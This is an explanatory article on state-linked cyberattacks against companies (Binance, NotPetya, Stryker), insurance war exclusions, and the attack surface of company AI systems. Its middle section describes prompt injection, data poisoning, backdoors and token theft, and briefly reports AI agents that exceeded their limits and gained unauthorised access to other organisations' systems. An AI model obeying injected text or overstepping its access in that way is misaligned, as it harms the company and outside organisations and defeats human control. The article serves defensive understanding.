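# Cyberwarfare against business and the security of company AI systems

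## Who attacks companies, and what a company AI system consists of

Governments and criminal groups break into companies' computers to read secrets, destroy data, or steal or extort money. Over the past few years, companies have connected AI models to their email, files and payment systems. Some attackers now use AI to break in, and some attack the AI itself, though most of their methods are old.

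### Cyberwarfare, narrow and broad

In the narrow sense, cyberwarfare means cyberattacks on an enemy state that do harm comparable to armed force. Richard Clarke, a former US national security coordinator, defined it somewhat more broadly in 2010 as a state entering another nation's computers to cause damage or disruption. Scholars have never settled on one definition. The broad sense covers any cyber operation by a state or a state-linked group (hackers who work for a government or with its backing), including operations that reach businesses. This sense is the useful one for a company, because a shipping line whose computers stop working has the same problem whether or not a lawyer would call the attack war. The distinction may matter a great deal to its insurer, however, as victims of the 2017 NotPetya malware found.

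Most incidents don't count as cyberwarfare in the narrow sense because they break little and kill few people. In 2015 a cyberattack cut the power to 230,000 customers in Ukraine, and in 2017 the WannaCry malware disrupted British hospitals. Neither led to military action. By long custom, spying doesn't count as an act of war. Governments tend to respond with economic sanctions or a cyberattack of their own, but in May 2019 Israeli forces destroyed a building that they associated with a cyberattack.

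The harm can still be large. The Oxford academic Lucas Kello proposed the word "unpeace" in 2017 for nonviolent attacks that may still harm a society more than some armed attacks do. Howard Schmidt, who coordinated cybersecurity in the Obama administration, called cyberwar "a terrible metaphor". Both could be right, because the damage can be enormous even if the word "war" suggests the wrong remedy.

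### Four motives

Attackers go after companies for four main reasons.

- Espionage: from 2003 the intruders behind a campaign known as Titan Rain probed the computer systems of American defence contractors.
- Sabotage: in 2013 attackers paralysed the servers of South Korean financial institutions.
- Revenue: in October 2026 thieves took about $6.3 billion in cryptocurrency from the exchange Binance, a theft that the FBI blames on North Korea.
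- Extortion: in 2017 WannaCry locked files on computers around the world and displayed a demand for payment.

Investigators have linked three of these four to North Korea, including WannaCry and the 2013 attack, according to ABC News' *North Korea denies involvement in Binance hack, criticizes FBI probe* (2026). Motive is therefore a poor guide to who is behind an attack. The apparent motive can also be misleading, as with NotPetya, which functioned as sabotage although it looked like extortion.

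### The Binance theft

Binance, the world's largest cryptocurrency exchange, keeps some of its coins in "hot wallets", which stay online so that withdrawals go through quickly. Software signs each withdrawal with a secret number called the private key. Martin (2026), in *Binance hit by record $6.3 billion crypto hack, scrambles to freeze funds*, reports that Binance found no evidence of a leaked key. The thieves didn't need one because they got inside the company and sent commands to the signing software.

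The intruders took about five months to get inside Binance, according to the incident report the company published on 3 November. *Fake Interview of Software Engineer Led to Binance Mega-Heist* (Muncaster, 2026) recounts that in June an engineer on the wallet team clicked a malicious search advertisement and downloaded a doctored copy of Homebrew, a tool for installing software on Macs. Binance noticed, replaced the computer and changed the engineer's credentials, but by then the intruders knew what the engineer worked on and with whom.

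In September they approached a second engineer through a genuine recruitment site. *Binance says a fake job interview led to its $6.3B hack* (Constantin, 2026) describes several rounds of interviews for a company that did not exist, including a video call with its supposed chief executive. The engineer then downloaded a coding test onto a work computer. The test contained malware that the computer's security software failed to detect.

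On 20 October the intruders used this computer, together with an internal AI tool, to take over the machines of two wallet engineers. One was the engineer from June, whose computer held an access token, a digital key that lets one program act in another without a password. This token let its holder install programs on Binance's servers. On 29 October the intruders used it to launch a malicious script. Between 20:05 and 20:09 UTC, five hot wallets sent 233.46 million units of the cryptocurrency XRP to an address the thieves controlled. Other coins followed, and most of the money was gone within about 20 minutes.

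Muncaster's account does not make clear what part the AI tool played. The intruders may have got it to carry out instructions it should have refused. Or the tool may simply have had access to colleagues' machines, which gave the same access to whoever controlled the second engineer's computer. These faults need different fixes, and Binance said it rebuilt both the tool and its access controls. It said it also rebuilt the wallet system, cancelled engineers' old credentials and tokens, and had stopped 57 suspected North Korean attacks earlier in the year. Tyler Reguly of the security firm Fortra told Muncaster that companies should expect staff to interview for other jobs on company time, and should control what a work laptop can download and run. Reguly conceded that developers' laptops are among the hardest to lock down without getting in the way of the work.

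Binance suspended deposits and withdrawals until 1 November. By 12 November it had replaced the missing coins from its reserves, according to The Korea Herald's *Binance says all asset losses from N. Korea-linked cyberattack covered* (2026). It is less clear how much the company will recover. Binance counted about $2.85 billion as frozen or intercepted by 3 November. TRM Labs' *North Korea Steals USD 6.36 Billion From Binance in the Largest Hack* reports about $2.7 billion frozen and roughly $2.4 billion still with the attacker, which leaves about $1.3 billion of the $6.36 billion total unaccounted for.

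### Naming the attacker

Attribution is the judgement of who carried out an attack, together with the evidence and the investigators' confidence in it. The evidence usually includes traces in the malware and the servers, habits that match earlier attacks, the path of the money, and intelligence that governments keep secret. Intruders know this and remove the evidence they can. Binance's chief executive, Richard Teng, said the thieves had used a self-destruct mechanism that erased their tools and traces as they went.

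Anyone can read the ledgers (blockchains) that record every cryptocurrency transfer, and nobody can erase them. This helps to explain how TRM Labs, a US firm that traces such transfers, could blame North Korea "with high confidence" less than nine hours after the first withdrawals, going by the time stamp on The Korea Times' *Blockchain analysis firm TRM says N. Korea behind $6.3 bil. Binance crypto* (2026). The firm cited both ledger evidence and other intelligence. Chainalysis, a competitor, reached the same conclusion. Two days after the theft, the FBI named a North Korean operation known as TraderTraitor. It also published a list of the addresses that held the stolen coins, as Greig (2026) reports in *FBI blames N. Korea's TraderTraitor for Binance theft*. Outsiders can follow the coins from those addresses, but the addresses carry no names, and outsiders mostly have to take on trust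 the evidence linking them to a government. The three judgements are also not fully independent, since all of them draw on the same ledgers.

North Korea denies the theft. Kim Yo Jong, the sister of the country's leader, called the FBI's announcement "a trite provocation". President Trump, who wants to restart diplomacy with North Korea, told reporters "We don't know if it's North Korea", but said investigators might still conclude that it was. Neither remark addresses the evidence, and North Korea has denied most of the attacks linked to it. North Korea is probably responsible, though nobody has proved it publicly.

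Sources differ on how to name North Korea's hacking groups and on how much cryptocurrency they have stolen. *TraderTraitor*, a 2022 advisory from the US cybersecurity agency CISA, the FBI and the Treasury, lists Lazarus Group, APT38, BlueNoroff and Stardust Chollima as security companies' names for the same state-sponsored group. Other researchers use TraderTraitor as the name of one North Korean group among several. TRM Labs' *North Korea Has Stolen USD 12.8 Billion in Crypto* counts thefts since 2017 and attributes $7.4 billion of that total to 2026 alone. Chainalysis counts more than $13 billion since 2021. Its total is larger even though it covers a shorter period, so the two firms must be counting different thefts or valuing them differently.

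State and criminal hacking overlap in several ways. Both kinds of attacker buy tools on the same black markets and reuse what others have published, so a familiar piece of malware proves little about who used it. States also rely on criminals to launder money. Michael Barnhart, who tracks North Korean hackers at the security firm DTEX, told Greig that TraderTraitor passes stolen funds almost at once to Chinese launderers in exchange for a lump sum or a percentage. The launderers then bear the risk of the money being frozen. If Barnhart is right, criminals working for a state were largely responsible for the rapid movement of funds after the Binance theft, which the tracing firm Elliptic counted as about 40,000 transactions through some 12,000 wallets. Some state-linked groups also pose as independent activists, or "hacktivists". Investigators say this of Handala, the name behind the 2026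 attack on the medical-device maker Stryker.

### One question's path through a company AI system

Binance's AI tool was only one step in a long intrusion, but such a tool has obvious value to an intruder. A company AI system consists of a model and the data, software, accounts and connected tools through which a business uses it. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues, 2026) drew on 23 experts to identify what investigators need to know after an attack on an AI agent, a model that takes actions through software tools. An attacker could target any item on the paper's list, which includes permissions, memory, suppliers and logs.

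Suppose a sales manager at a machine parts maker asks the company's assistant what discount the company promised the customer in Rotterdam, and asks it to send that customer the renewal contract.

The first part of the system is the training data, which shaped the model before it was put into use. A supplier trained the model on a large body of text, and the company may have trained it further on its own quotes and letters. A thief who reaches this data gets the company's business secrets in one place. An attacker who can add to it may attempt data poisoning, which means planting material that changes how the model later behaves. The result can be a backdoor, hidden behaviour that appears only when a chosen trigger is present, such as a particular phrase in a question.

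The model consists of weights, the numbers learned in training. Whoever copies them can run the model without paying for it or obeying its owner's rules. An outsider who can't reach the weights may try distillation, which means asking the model a great many questions and training another model on the answers. An attacker could also replace the file of weights with an altered one, or send large numbers of queries that the company has to pay for. A business that rents its model over the internet must trust the supplier to guard the weights well.

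The manager's question passes through a software library before it reaches the model. The library, often free code that outsiders maintain, combines the question with the company's standing instructions, adds the key to the company's paid account with the model service, and sends everything to the model. Few people in the company will have heard of this library, yet it handles every question and answer. If someone inserts malicious code into an update, the company may install it without checking it. This is a supply-chain attack, which reaches its victims through software or a supplier they trust. The attacker can steal the keys and the text of the conversations, and can alter answers on their way back.

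The model holds no record of what anyone promised Rotterdam, so the system searches the company's reference documents and gives the model the passages it finds along with the question. If the search doesn't check the user's permissions, an intruder in a junior employee's account can retrieve salaries or merger plans. An attacker who can edit the documents can change the discount. A subtler method is prompt injection, in which someone places text in a document or an email so that the AI treats it as an instruction. It works because the model receives the question and the document as one run of text and can't reliably tell which parts come from its user. Pustozerova and colleagues point out that the attacker needs no direct control over the agent, and that this kind of tampering happens while the agent is working, long after training. Some agents also keep a memory between conversations, and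 a false entry there can cause errors for weeks.

To send the contract, the assistant needs access to a tool, the mail system. With that access it becomes an AI agent, and a mistake or a trick has effects outside the conversation. An attacker who manipulates the agent can make it send the contract to the wrong person, attach other files, delete records or, if the company has connected its bank, make a payment. Someone who tampers with the tool itself can change what it does even when the agent uses it correctly.

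The mail system accepts the agent's request because the agent has an account there, usually with an access token. A thief who copies the token can open the mail without going through the AI, much as the Binance intruders used an engineer's token to reach the company's servers. How much the thief can do then depends on what the company allowed the account to do. This is the reason for the rule of least privilege, which gives each person, program or agent only the access its task needs. This assistant needs to read sales files and send mail to customers, but it doesn't need access to the payroll.

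Finally, the system logs who asked, which documents it fetched and which tools it used. These logs often contain confidential text that passed through the system, so they are worth stealing, and an intruder who alters or deletes them makes the attack hard to reconstruct. Many companies may also keep too little log data. From December 2027 at the earliest, the European Union's AI Act will require logs of high-risk systems to be kept for at least six months. Pustozerova and colleagues observe that the Act does not prescribe how to record tool use or changes to memory, and that six months may pass before anyone notices an attack built up in small steps.

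### Attacks with AI and attacks on AI

In an attack with AI, the attacker uses a model as a tool, for instance to write malware or run an intrusion. The victim need not own any AI. In an attack on AI, the attacker targets the company AI system or gets in through it, for example by stealing its data, altering its behaviour or using its access. One incident can be both. Defending against AI-driven intruders mostly requires the same security measures companies have always needed, but they must work faster. Protecting a company's own AI system also requires limiting what the model is allowed to read and do.

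The Binance theft involved an attack on AI, since the intruders went through an internal AI tool. It is unclear whether they also attacked with AI. Constantin mentions security experts' warnings that such groups may be using it. Elliptic's co-founder, Tom Robinson, thought the laundering ran on ordinary automation under human oversight, without an AI agent.

Pustozerova and colleagues cite studies showing that attackers overwhelmingly prefer phishing, stolen passwords and supply-chain attacks to sophisticated attacks on the model itself, because the older methods are cheaper and more reliable. Those studies date from 2023 and 2024, before many companies let AI agents send mail or run code, so the preference may be weakening. The Binance case still largely fits the pattern, since the attackers relied mostly on a fake recruiter, a doctored developer tool and a stolen token.

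Some incidents have no outside attacker. Pustozerova and colleagues distinguish security, which protects an AI system from malicious outsiders, from safety, which protects outsiders from the AI system. They point to recent incidents involving OpenAI and Anthropic in which agents exceeded their intended limits and gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. To the affected organisation, this looks like an attack with AI, and its investigators may spend days looking for a state or a gang before they trace it to an AI developer.

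## NotPetya, 2017: a state attack that spread to companies, and the dispute over who pays

On 27 June 2017, malware now called NotPetya broke out in Ukraine and spread to companies in at least 64 countries. It was a wiper, malware that erases data or devices with no real offer to restore them. Ukraine, Britain and the United States blame Russia, which denies it. The insurers of two of the largest victims, the drug company Merck and the snack maker Mondelez, refused to pay because they regarded the attack as something close to an act of war.

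### How it spread

Most businesses in Ukraine filed their taxes with M.E.Doc, an accounting program made by a local firm, Intellect Service. *NotPetya*, a Columbia University case study (Steinberg, Stepan and Neary, 2021), reports that the attackers stole an employee's password and exploited a server that nobody had updated for four years. They then put a backdoor in M.E.Doc's updates, which made this a supply-chain attack.

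A Merck server in Ukraine automatically checked for updates and installed the altered program. The Superior Court of New Jersey, Appellate Division, in *Merck & Co., Inc. v. ACE American Insurance Company* (2023), quotes Merck's internal investigation, which found that intruders broke into the software firm before 14 April. From then until late June, they could explore customers' networks, disguising their traffic as routine update checks.

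Once released, NotPetya spread without human help. It got into Windows computers with EternalBlue, a tool that hackers had stolen from the US National Security Agency and published that April. Microsoft had already issued a fix, but many companies hadn't installed it. A second tool, Mimikatz, collected passwords from the memory of infected computers. NotPetya used these passwords to enter other machines, which let it spread from unpatched computers to patched ones, as Crosignani, Macchiavelli and Silva (2020) explain in *Pirates without Borders*. At Merck it infected about 10,000 machines in ninety seconds, 20,000 within five minutes, and more than 40,000 in total.

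The Danish shipping company Maersk had M.E.Doc on a computer in Odessa. Maersk's global network had few internal barriers, a weakness its IT executives had reported. The company had budgeted for a redesign, but the work didn't count towards the executives' pay and never went ahead. Staff took about two hours to disconnect the network, and the attack paralysed 17 of the company's 76 ports.

### Why paying could not undo it

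NotPetya displayed a demand for $300 in Bitcoin for a key to the locked files, and victims paid thousands of dollars within hours. Crosignani and colleagues note that NotPetya's creators built in no way to track which key belonged to which victim, so payment could not bring the data back.

Companies could recover only from copies that the malware had not reached. Maersk found backups of most of its servers, but not of its domain controllers, the roughly 150 machines that determine which users can access which systems. It had set them up to restore one another and had not planned for losing them all at once. One survived, in Ghana, because a power cut had taken the office offline. The office's internet connection was too slow to send the data, so one employee carried it to Nigeria and another flew it to Britain. Rebuilding 4,000 servers and 45,000 PCs took ten days, and full recovery took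 nearly two months. Maersk then moved to Windows 10, required a second proof of identity at login, and reportedly approved almost every security feature its IT staff asked for.

### Who did it

Ukraine's security service blamed Russia for NotPetya within days. Britain and then the United States did the same in February 2018, nearly eight months after the attack. The White House press secretary, quoted in Fortune (2018), called the attack part of the Kremlin's effort to destabilise Ukraine. In October 2020 a US grand jury indicted six officers of the GRU, Russia's military intelligence agency, over NotPetya and other attacks. Russia has pointed out that Russian companies, including the oil producer Rosneft, suffered too. That proves little, because self-spreading malware also reaches companies its makers never meant to hit.

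It is less clear whether the attackers meant to hit foreign companies. Steinberg and colleagues think Russia wanted to punish them for doing business in Ukraine, while Crosignani and colleagues describe the wider spread as inadvertent. The choice of M.E.Doc fits either view, since foreign subsidiaries in Ukraine also used it.

### What it cost

The usual estimate of NotPetya's total damage, $10 billion, comes from a White House assessment. Company accounts support only part of it. Crosignani and colleagues identified eight listed companies outside Ukraine and Russia that NotPetya hit directly, and the costs in their table add up to about $1.8 billion. They conservatively estimate that those companies' customers lost another $7.3 billion in profits, with most of the harm falling on customers that had few other suppliers. These sums leave out Ukrainian firms, hospitals and government bodies,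 so $10 billion may be too low if it is meant to include knock-on losses.

The White House called NotPetya the most costly cyberattack in history. But the Irregular Warfare Initiative's *Cyber Attacks in Perspective* counts 21 "cyber catastrophes" since 1998 and puts NotPetya's cost, $11.9 billion adjusted for inflation, below the average for the group.

Maersk put its loss at $250 million to $300 million, according to Fox Business' *Maersk Slides to 3Q Net Loss After Booking Impairment Charge*, though some of its staff reportedly thought this was too low. Crosignani and colleagues, drawing on company filings and news reports, put Mondelez's loss at $180 million, including $84 million for investigating the damage and restoring computers.

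Estimates of Merck's losses from NotPetya range from $670 million to $870 million, probably because only some include the sales it expected to lose in 2018. Merck's *2017 Form 10-K*, its annual report to the US financial regulator, lists $260 million in lost sales and $285 million in costs, after subtracting about $45 million in insurance payments. Merck also borrowed vaccine doses from a government stockpile, partly because production had stopped, and this lowered that year's sales by $125 million. These amounts total $670 million, and adding the $200 million in sales that Merck expected to lose in 2018 gives $870 million. But Merck recovered the vaccine sales in 2018 and lost only $150 million in sales to the attack that year, so its own final figures total about $695 million.

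### Merck's insurance case

Merck claimed about twice as much from its insurers, more than $1.4 billion according to the law firm K&L Gates' *After Important Cyber Insurance Victory for Policyholders* (2023). The appeal ruling doesn't explain the difference. Insurers calculate losses under the rules in their policies, which may differ from the rules a company uses in its accounts.

Merck's "all risks" property insurance policies provided up to $1.75 billion of cover above the first $150 million of any loss. They expressly covered the destruction or corruption of data and software, but a war exclusion removed cover for losses caused by "hostile or warlike action in time of peace or war" by a government, its armed forces or its agents. In August 2018, most of the insurers refused to pay. Their consultant, Kroll, had concluded "with high confidence" that people working for Russia were very likely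 behind the attack.

By the time of the appeal many insurers had settled, and eight were still contesting about $699 million. They conceded that "warlike" might not fit and relied instead on "hostile", which they read as covering any government action that showed ill will or a desire to harm. That reading would extend the exclusion to almost any damage a state caused on purpose.

The court rejected this argument in May 2023. Under New Jersey law, an insurer has to prove that an exclusion applies, and courts read exclusions narrowly. The judges held that this exclusion required military action, and that an attack on an accounting software supplier and its civilian customers did not qualify, whoever launched it. They therefore did not have to decide whether Russia was responsible.

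Older cases helped Merck. In 1922 a court considered two ships that had collided through bad navigation while sailing in a wartime convoy. It did not treat the collision as a war loss, even though war was the reason for the convoy. A case from Vietnam was more favorable to the insurers. A flare used in military operations had drifted onto a milk plant and burned it, and the court applied the exclusion although nobody had aimed at the plant. The New Jersey judges distinguished that case because the flare was part of actual fighting.

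The law firm Kennedys, in *What is Hostile or Warlike?*, called the earlier trial ruling for Merck plainly wrong. It objected that the trial judge had limited the exclusion to "traditional" warfare, a word the policy doesn't contain, and had relied on cases from before the internet. The first objection has some force. The appeal judges also treated NotPetya as wholly outside any armed conflict, although Russian and Ukrainian forces were fighting at the time. But the trial judge had also observed that insurers knew about state cyberattacks for years and left the wording as it was, which weakens Kennedys' argument because they could have written a clearer clause.

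New Jersey's Supreme Court agreed to hear the case, but the last three insurers settled on 3 January 2024, just before oral argument (Bloomberg Law, *Merck $1.4 Billion Cyberhack Settlement Ends 'Warlike' Act Claim*, 2024). The terms are confidential, so outsiders don't know how much of its claim Merck recovered.

### Mondelez v. Zurich

Mondelez lost 1,700 servers and 24,000 laptops and claimed $100 million from Zurich American, according to The Record's *Mondelez and Zurich reach settlement in NotPetya cyberattack insurance suit*. Garrie and Rosen (2019) report that Zurich negotiated for months and then refused the whole claim, citing its exclusion for hostile or warlike action. Mondelez sued in Chicago in October 2018. Like Merck, it argued that insurers had previously applied such exclusions only to physical armed conflict.

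Zurich's wording was somewhat broader than that in Merck's policies. As quoted by Masters (2022), it excluded loss caused "directly or indirectly" by hostile action, whatever else contributed to it. That would have made it harder for Mondelez to argue that it was only a bystander. But the central words were the same, and both insurers would have lost under the New Jersey reading of "hostile". The Mondelez case reached a jury trial in October 2022, but the parties settled on undisclosed terms before the trial ended. Neither dispute produced a ruling from a state's highest court.

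### The clauses Lloyd's required from 2023

Lloyd's of London is a marketplace where many groups of investors, called syndicates, sell insurance. In August 2022 it ordered them to add an exclusion to every policy sold specifically against cyberattacks. Clifford Chance's *Lloyd's cyber war exclusion* (2023) explains that from 31 March 2023 these policies had to exclude losses from state-backed attacks, within limits that Lloyd's set. Munich Re, one of the largest cyber insurers, supported the change. DAC Beachcroft's *State-backed cyber-attack exclusions* (2024) reports that some syndicates complained of a disadvantage because competitors outside Lloyd's did not have to add the exclusion.

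Syndicates can choose among several model clauses. They differ mainly in what happens to companies that a state attack hits by accident.

- Lloyd's Market Association's *War and Cyber Operation Exclusion No. 1* (2023) is the strictest. It excludes every loss from a state's cyber operation, in war or peace.
- Lloyd's Market Association's *War and Cyber Operation Exclusion No. 3* (2023) excludes attacks that form part of a war. In peacetime it excludes only attacks that seriously harm a country's defence or its ability to function, for instance by stopping its banks, hospitals or power supply. The clause calls such a country an "impacted state".
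- Lloyd's Market Association's *War and Cyber Operation Exclusion No. 4* (2023) has the same exclusions but makes an exception for spillover. In peacetime it keeps cover for computers that stand outside the impacted state.

All three also deal with attribution. An earlier version, Lloyd's Market Association's *War, Cyber War and Cyber Operation Exclusion No. 4* (2021), treated the conclusion of the government of the country where the damaged computers were located as the main evidence. Until that government reached a conclusion, the insurer would pay nothing and could rely on a reasonable inference that a state was responsible. If the clause had applied to NotPetya, a company with computers in the United States could have waited nearly eight months for the US government to name Russia.

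The 2023 clauses drop the freeze on payment. The insurer and customer consider any objectively reasonable evidence they have, which may include a government's statement, and the insurer still has to prove its case. This is fairer to the customer but may be hard to apply when outsiders can't see much of the evidence, as with the Binance theft.

### A $50 million policy put to the test

A hypothetical Dutch maker of machine parts has $50 million of cyber insurance. A state attacks another country through a software update, and the malware spreads to the company and causes exactly $50 million of insured losses. In this example, there is no deductible, and the insurer can prove that a state was responsible.

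| Situation | No. 1 pays | No. 3 pays | No. 4 pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peacetime; no country's essential services or defence suffer serious harm | $0 | $50 million | $50 million |
| Peacetime; essential services fail in the target country, and the company's computers are all elsewhere | $0 | $0 | $50 million |
| Peacetime; the company's computers are all in the country whose services have failed | $0 | $0 | $0 |
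| The attack is part of a war, wherever the computers are | $0 | $0 | $0 |

If the damage is outside the stricken country, the company could therefore recover all of its loss or none of it, depending on a clause it may never have compared with the alternatives. If the damage is inside that country, it recovers nothing under any of the clauses. If $30 million of the damage were in the Netherlands and $20 million at a factory in the stricken country, the insurer would pay $30 million under No. 4, because that clause excludes only the part of the loss in the stricken country.

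The company would also lose its cover under the spillover exception if the same malware shut down Dutch hospitals or banks badly enough to make the Netherlands an impacted state, even if the company's own position had not changed. The clauses set no figure for how severe the disruption must be.

NotPetya would have been a difficult case even under the new wording. Ukraine might well count as an impacted state, because its banks, transport and ministries suffered so badly. No. 4 would then cover Merck's computers in New Jersey but not its server in Ukraine. However, if NotPetya was part of the war between Russia and Ukraine, Merck would receive nothing for either. A court would therefore have to decide how closely the attack was connected to the fighting, a question much like the one in Merck's case. Stryker's losses in 2026, from an attack during a war, raise the same question.

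### State attacks and AI in 2025 and 2026

Since January 2025, Lloyd's has barred syndicates from using clauses that protect bystanders even when the attack is part of a war (Turk, 2024, *State backed cyber attack wordings*). Syndicates can still insure that risk, but they have to do so openly, for example in a separate product. They also report twice a year which clauses they use. The Lloyd's Market Association lists a milder type of clause, which sets a higher bar for peacetime attacks: another state must have responded with force, and the damage to infrastructure must be broad. The Association warns that whether any clause works will depend on the law and the facts. Insurers outside Lloyd's can set their own terms.

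The three model clauses in the table don't mention AI. They apply to an attack run by AI agents if a state directed or controlled it, but not if an ordinary criminal gang did. Location may matter more to companies that use AI. The exception in No. 4 covers a service provider's computers as well as the customer's own, but only if they are outside the impacted state. A company that rents a model running in a data centre in that state could lose cover for the resulting interruption, and many customers won't know where their model runs.

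Exclusions for AI have begun to appear in other kinds of insurance. In January 2026 Verisk, which drafts standard policy wordings for US insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies, which pay claims that outsiders bring against a company. A firm could therefore lose cover if its chatbot libels a competitor. If intruders erase its AI system, it would still turn to its cyber policy. Prompt injection may cause more disputes, because the agent uses its own valid account and an insurer might argue that nobody broke in. Merck's case gives companies some reason for optimism about unclear wording, at least in New Jersey, but a company would do better to get its insurer's answer in writing before it connects an agent to its bank.

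### Who should bear the loss

Insurers can pay for fires because few of their customers have one in the same year. Suppose an insurer sells a $50 million policy to 1,000 companies, and ten of them suffer a total loss in a typical year. It pays out $500 million, which it can collect by charging each customer $500,000 plus a margin. If one piece of malware ruins 400 customers in an afternoon, the insurer owes $20 billion, equal to forty years of premiums before the margin. Turk argues that state-backed attacks are especially dangerous in this way because they may be intended to make whole systems fail.

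This is a good argument for limiting cover, but a weaker one for basing the limit on who attacked. Turk acknowledges that some state attacks pose no such risk and that other events do. A criminal group's malware could ruin the same 400 customers, and these exclusions would not protect the insurer. No. 1 fits the argument worst because it excludes even a state's attack on a single company. No. 3 and No. 4 fit it better because, outside war, they depend on how much damage the attack does.

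Policyholders object that this takes cover away when they need it most. Bateman (2020), in *Does Your Cyber Insurance Cover a State-Sponsored Attack?*, argued that businesses face far more cyber risk than their protections can handle. A company can install updates and keep backups, but it can't stop a foreign government from attacking its tax software, and it can't easily check the evidence of who was responsible. In Merck's case, associations of hospitals, manufacturers and drug companies warned the court that the insurers' reading could undermine many kinds of policy their members rely on.

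Both sides are right about the risk, and no private clause removes it. If insurers don't cover the largest losses, their customers or taxpayers must. Companies that bought from NotPetya's direct victims had to rely largely on their own resources. Crosignani and colleagues found that these companies maintained investment and employment by running down their cash and drawing on bank credit lines at higher interest rates. Afterwards, they were also more likely to find new suppliers and drop those NotPetya had hit.

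## Stryker, 2026: a company's devices erased during a war

On 11 March 2026 attackers erased tens of thousands of computers and phones at Stryker, an American maker of artificial joints, surgical robots, hospital beds and defibrillators. The United States and Israel had gone to war with Iran eleven days earlier. A group called Handala, which the US government says is a front for Iran's intelligence ministry, claimed the attack. The attackers apparently used the console from which Stryker's IT staff manage its devices, whereas NotPetya's makers had needed malware that could spread from one machine to the next.

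### How the attackers erased the devices

Microsoft Intune is an online service that lets a company manage its laptops and phones from one place. A device joins the service once, usually at set-up, then carries out administrators' commands, such as installing a program or erasing all its data. If someone leaves a laptop on a train, an administrator can erase it before a thief reads the files.

Stryker has not publicly confirmed how the attack unfolded, but the security firm SOCRadar pieced together a likely sequence from press reports. In that sequence, the attackers took over an administrator's account and used it to create a new Global Administrator, a role with power over almost everything in a company's Microsoft systems. They then sent the erase command through Intune. A source familiar with the investigation told the news site BleepingComputer that the command wiped nearly 80,000 devices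 between 5:00 and 8:00 UTC, which was 1:00 to 4:00 a.m. at Stryker's headquarters in Michigan. It is unclear how the attackers got the first account, but Unit 42, the Palo Alto Networks team that helped Stryker investigate, has warned that recent Handala operations reportedly relied on phishing.

Malware scanners look for malicious files and suspicious program behavior, so they had little to detect. The erase commands came from Microsoft's own service, through a channel that every managed device is set up to trust, and a laptop has no way to verify that the real administrator sent them. The company had a better chance of catching the attack at the console, where a new account with full administrator rights and thousands of erase commands in one night should have looked very odd.

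The attackers did use some malware, however. On the day of the attack and for several days afterwards, Stryker said it had no indication of any. On 23 March, its *Customer Updates* (2026) reported that the attackers had used a malicious file to run commands that hid their activity. The file could not spread. The Justice Department had called the incident a "destructive malware attack", which describes the effect better than the method if the press reports are right. A scanner that caught the file might have exposed the intruders sooner, but it would not have blocked a valid command from Intune.

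Security Risk Advisors' *Stryker Corporation Cyberattack* (2026), a bulletin from the day of the attack, mentions reports that employees who had enrolled their own phones for work lost personal content when the phones were erased. Intune also has a command that removes only the company's data, and a company rarely needs more than that for privately owned phones.

### What Handala claimed and what Stryker confirmed

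Handala said it had erased more than 200,000 systems, servers and mobile devices, stolen 50 terabytes of data and forced Stryker's offices in 79 countries to close, according to the law firm Mishcon de Reya's *Stryker taken down by Iran-linked wiper attack* (2026). Stryker has confirmed much less. Its chief executive, Kevin Lobo, gave the only official device count in the *Q1 2026 Earnings Call Transcript* (2026).

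| | Handala's claim | Stryker's account |
|---|---|---|
| Devices erased | More than 200,000 | 40,000 laptops, plus other computers and phones that it did not count |
| Data stolen | 50 terabytes | No amount confirmed |
| Reach | Offices in 79 countries | A "global disruption", with no number of countries |

The Record's *FBI takes down leak sites tied to Iran’s Ministry of Intelligence* repeats the figure of 200,000 as fact, but it is probably too high. Stryker has about 53,000 employees, so 200,000 would mean nearly four erased machines per employee. The unofficial figure of 80,000 is easier to reconcile with Lobo's, since phones and other computers could account for the other 40,000.

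Some theft seems likely, because The Record reports that Handala posted information stolen from the company, but that doesn't establish the amount. Stryker said Unit 42 had found no evidence that the attackers reached customers' or suppliers' systems.

### The evidence linking Handala to Iran

Handala presents itself as a pro-Palestinian hacktivist group. SecurityWeek reports that security researchers widely regard it as a cover for Void Manticore, a state-linked group they believe takes direction from Iran's Ministry of Intelligence and Security. Handala described the Stryker attack as retaliation for cyberattacks on the "Axis of Resistance", the alliance led by Iran.

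On 19 March, eight days after the attack, the Justice Department announced that it had seized four websites that it said the ministry controlled. The FBI had linked them through shared leak sites, Iranian internet addresses and a common method, in which hackers destroy or steal data and then publicise the attack under the name of an invented activist group. Two of the sites belonged to an older invented group that claimed thefts from the Albanian government in 2022, apparently because Albania supported an Iranian opposition movement. Someone using a Handala email account also sent death threats to Iranian dissidents and journalists abroad. Iran's government has a clearer motive than pro-Palestinian campaigners for targeting Albania and Iranian dissidents.

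This evidence is stronger on who ran the websites than on who erased the laptops. Anyone can claim an attack, and Iranian internet addresses prove little by themselves because intruders can route their traffic through other countries. The FBI's partly redacted affidavit doesn't name Stryker, though Cybersecurity Dive notes that the details match. The link between the website and the intrusion is the stolen files, if they are genuine. Iran's ministry was probably responsible, which could also matter to Stryker's insurers because of war exclusions.

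Soon after the seizures, people claiming to be Handala opened a new site and threatened further attacks. The State Department offered up to $10 million for information on foreign government hackers who attack critical infrastructure. According to The Record, Israeli officials said airstrikes had killed several of the Iranian leaders behind Handala. If that is true, it is a rare case of a government responding to hackers with armed force, although Israel and Iran were already at war.

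### The attacks on supermarket refrigeration

The facts are much less clear in a later case, the cyberattacks against refrigeration in European supermarkets that Axios reported on 6 November 2026. Nobody has established who carried them out or shown that the attackers used AI. It would be a mistake to count them as state attacks or AI attacks just because both have become common.

A supermarket would also have less time to recover. Stryker could replace laptops over several weeks while surgeons used stock already in hospitals, but chilled food can spoil within hours. A supermarket therefore needs a way to run its refrigerators by hand, or at least to keep them cold while their controls aren't working, whether the attacker is a government, a gang or a teenager.

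### Three weeks without production

The attack stopped Stryker's ordering, manufacturing and shipping. Cybersecurity Dive reported that sales representatives took some orders by hand and that Britain's National Health Service set up an interim ordering system. Lobo said the company couldn't make products for almost three weeks. It was fully operational again in the week of 1 April.

Stryker said its medical products remained safe throughout. Several of its hospital communication services ran on Amazon's or Google's cloud, separate from the Microsoft systems under attack. Maersk had no such protection from NotPetya because its network had few internal barriers.

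Hospitals were still affected. Prosecutors quoted by The Record said some hospitals temporarily disconnected from Stryker because they feared the attack would reach them, and that the disruption in some cases interfered with emergency care in Maryland. Clinicians there had to rely on radio and spoken descriptions. Stryker said that LIFENET, its system for transmitting patient data, worked normally, but that some hospitals and software suppliers may have paused their use of it. Both accounts could be true. A hospital that remembered NotPetya had good reason to disconnect before it knew whether it was at risk, even though disconnecting also caused some disruption.

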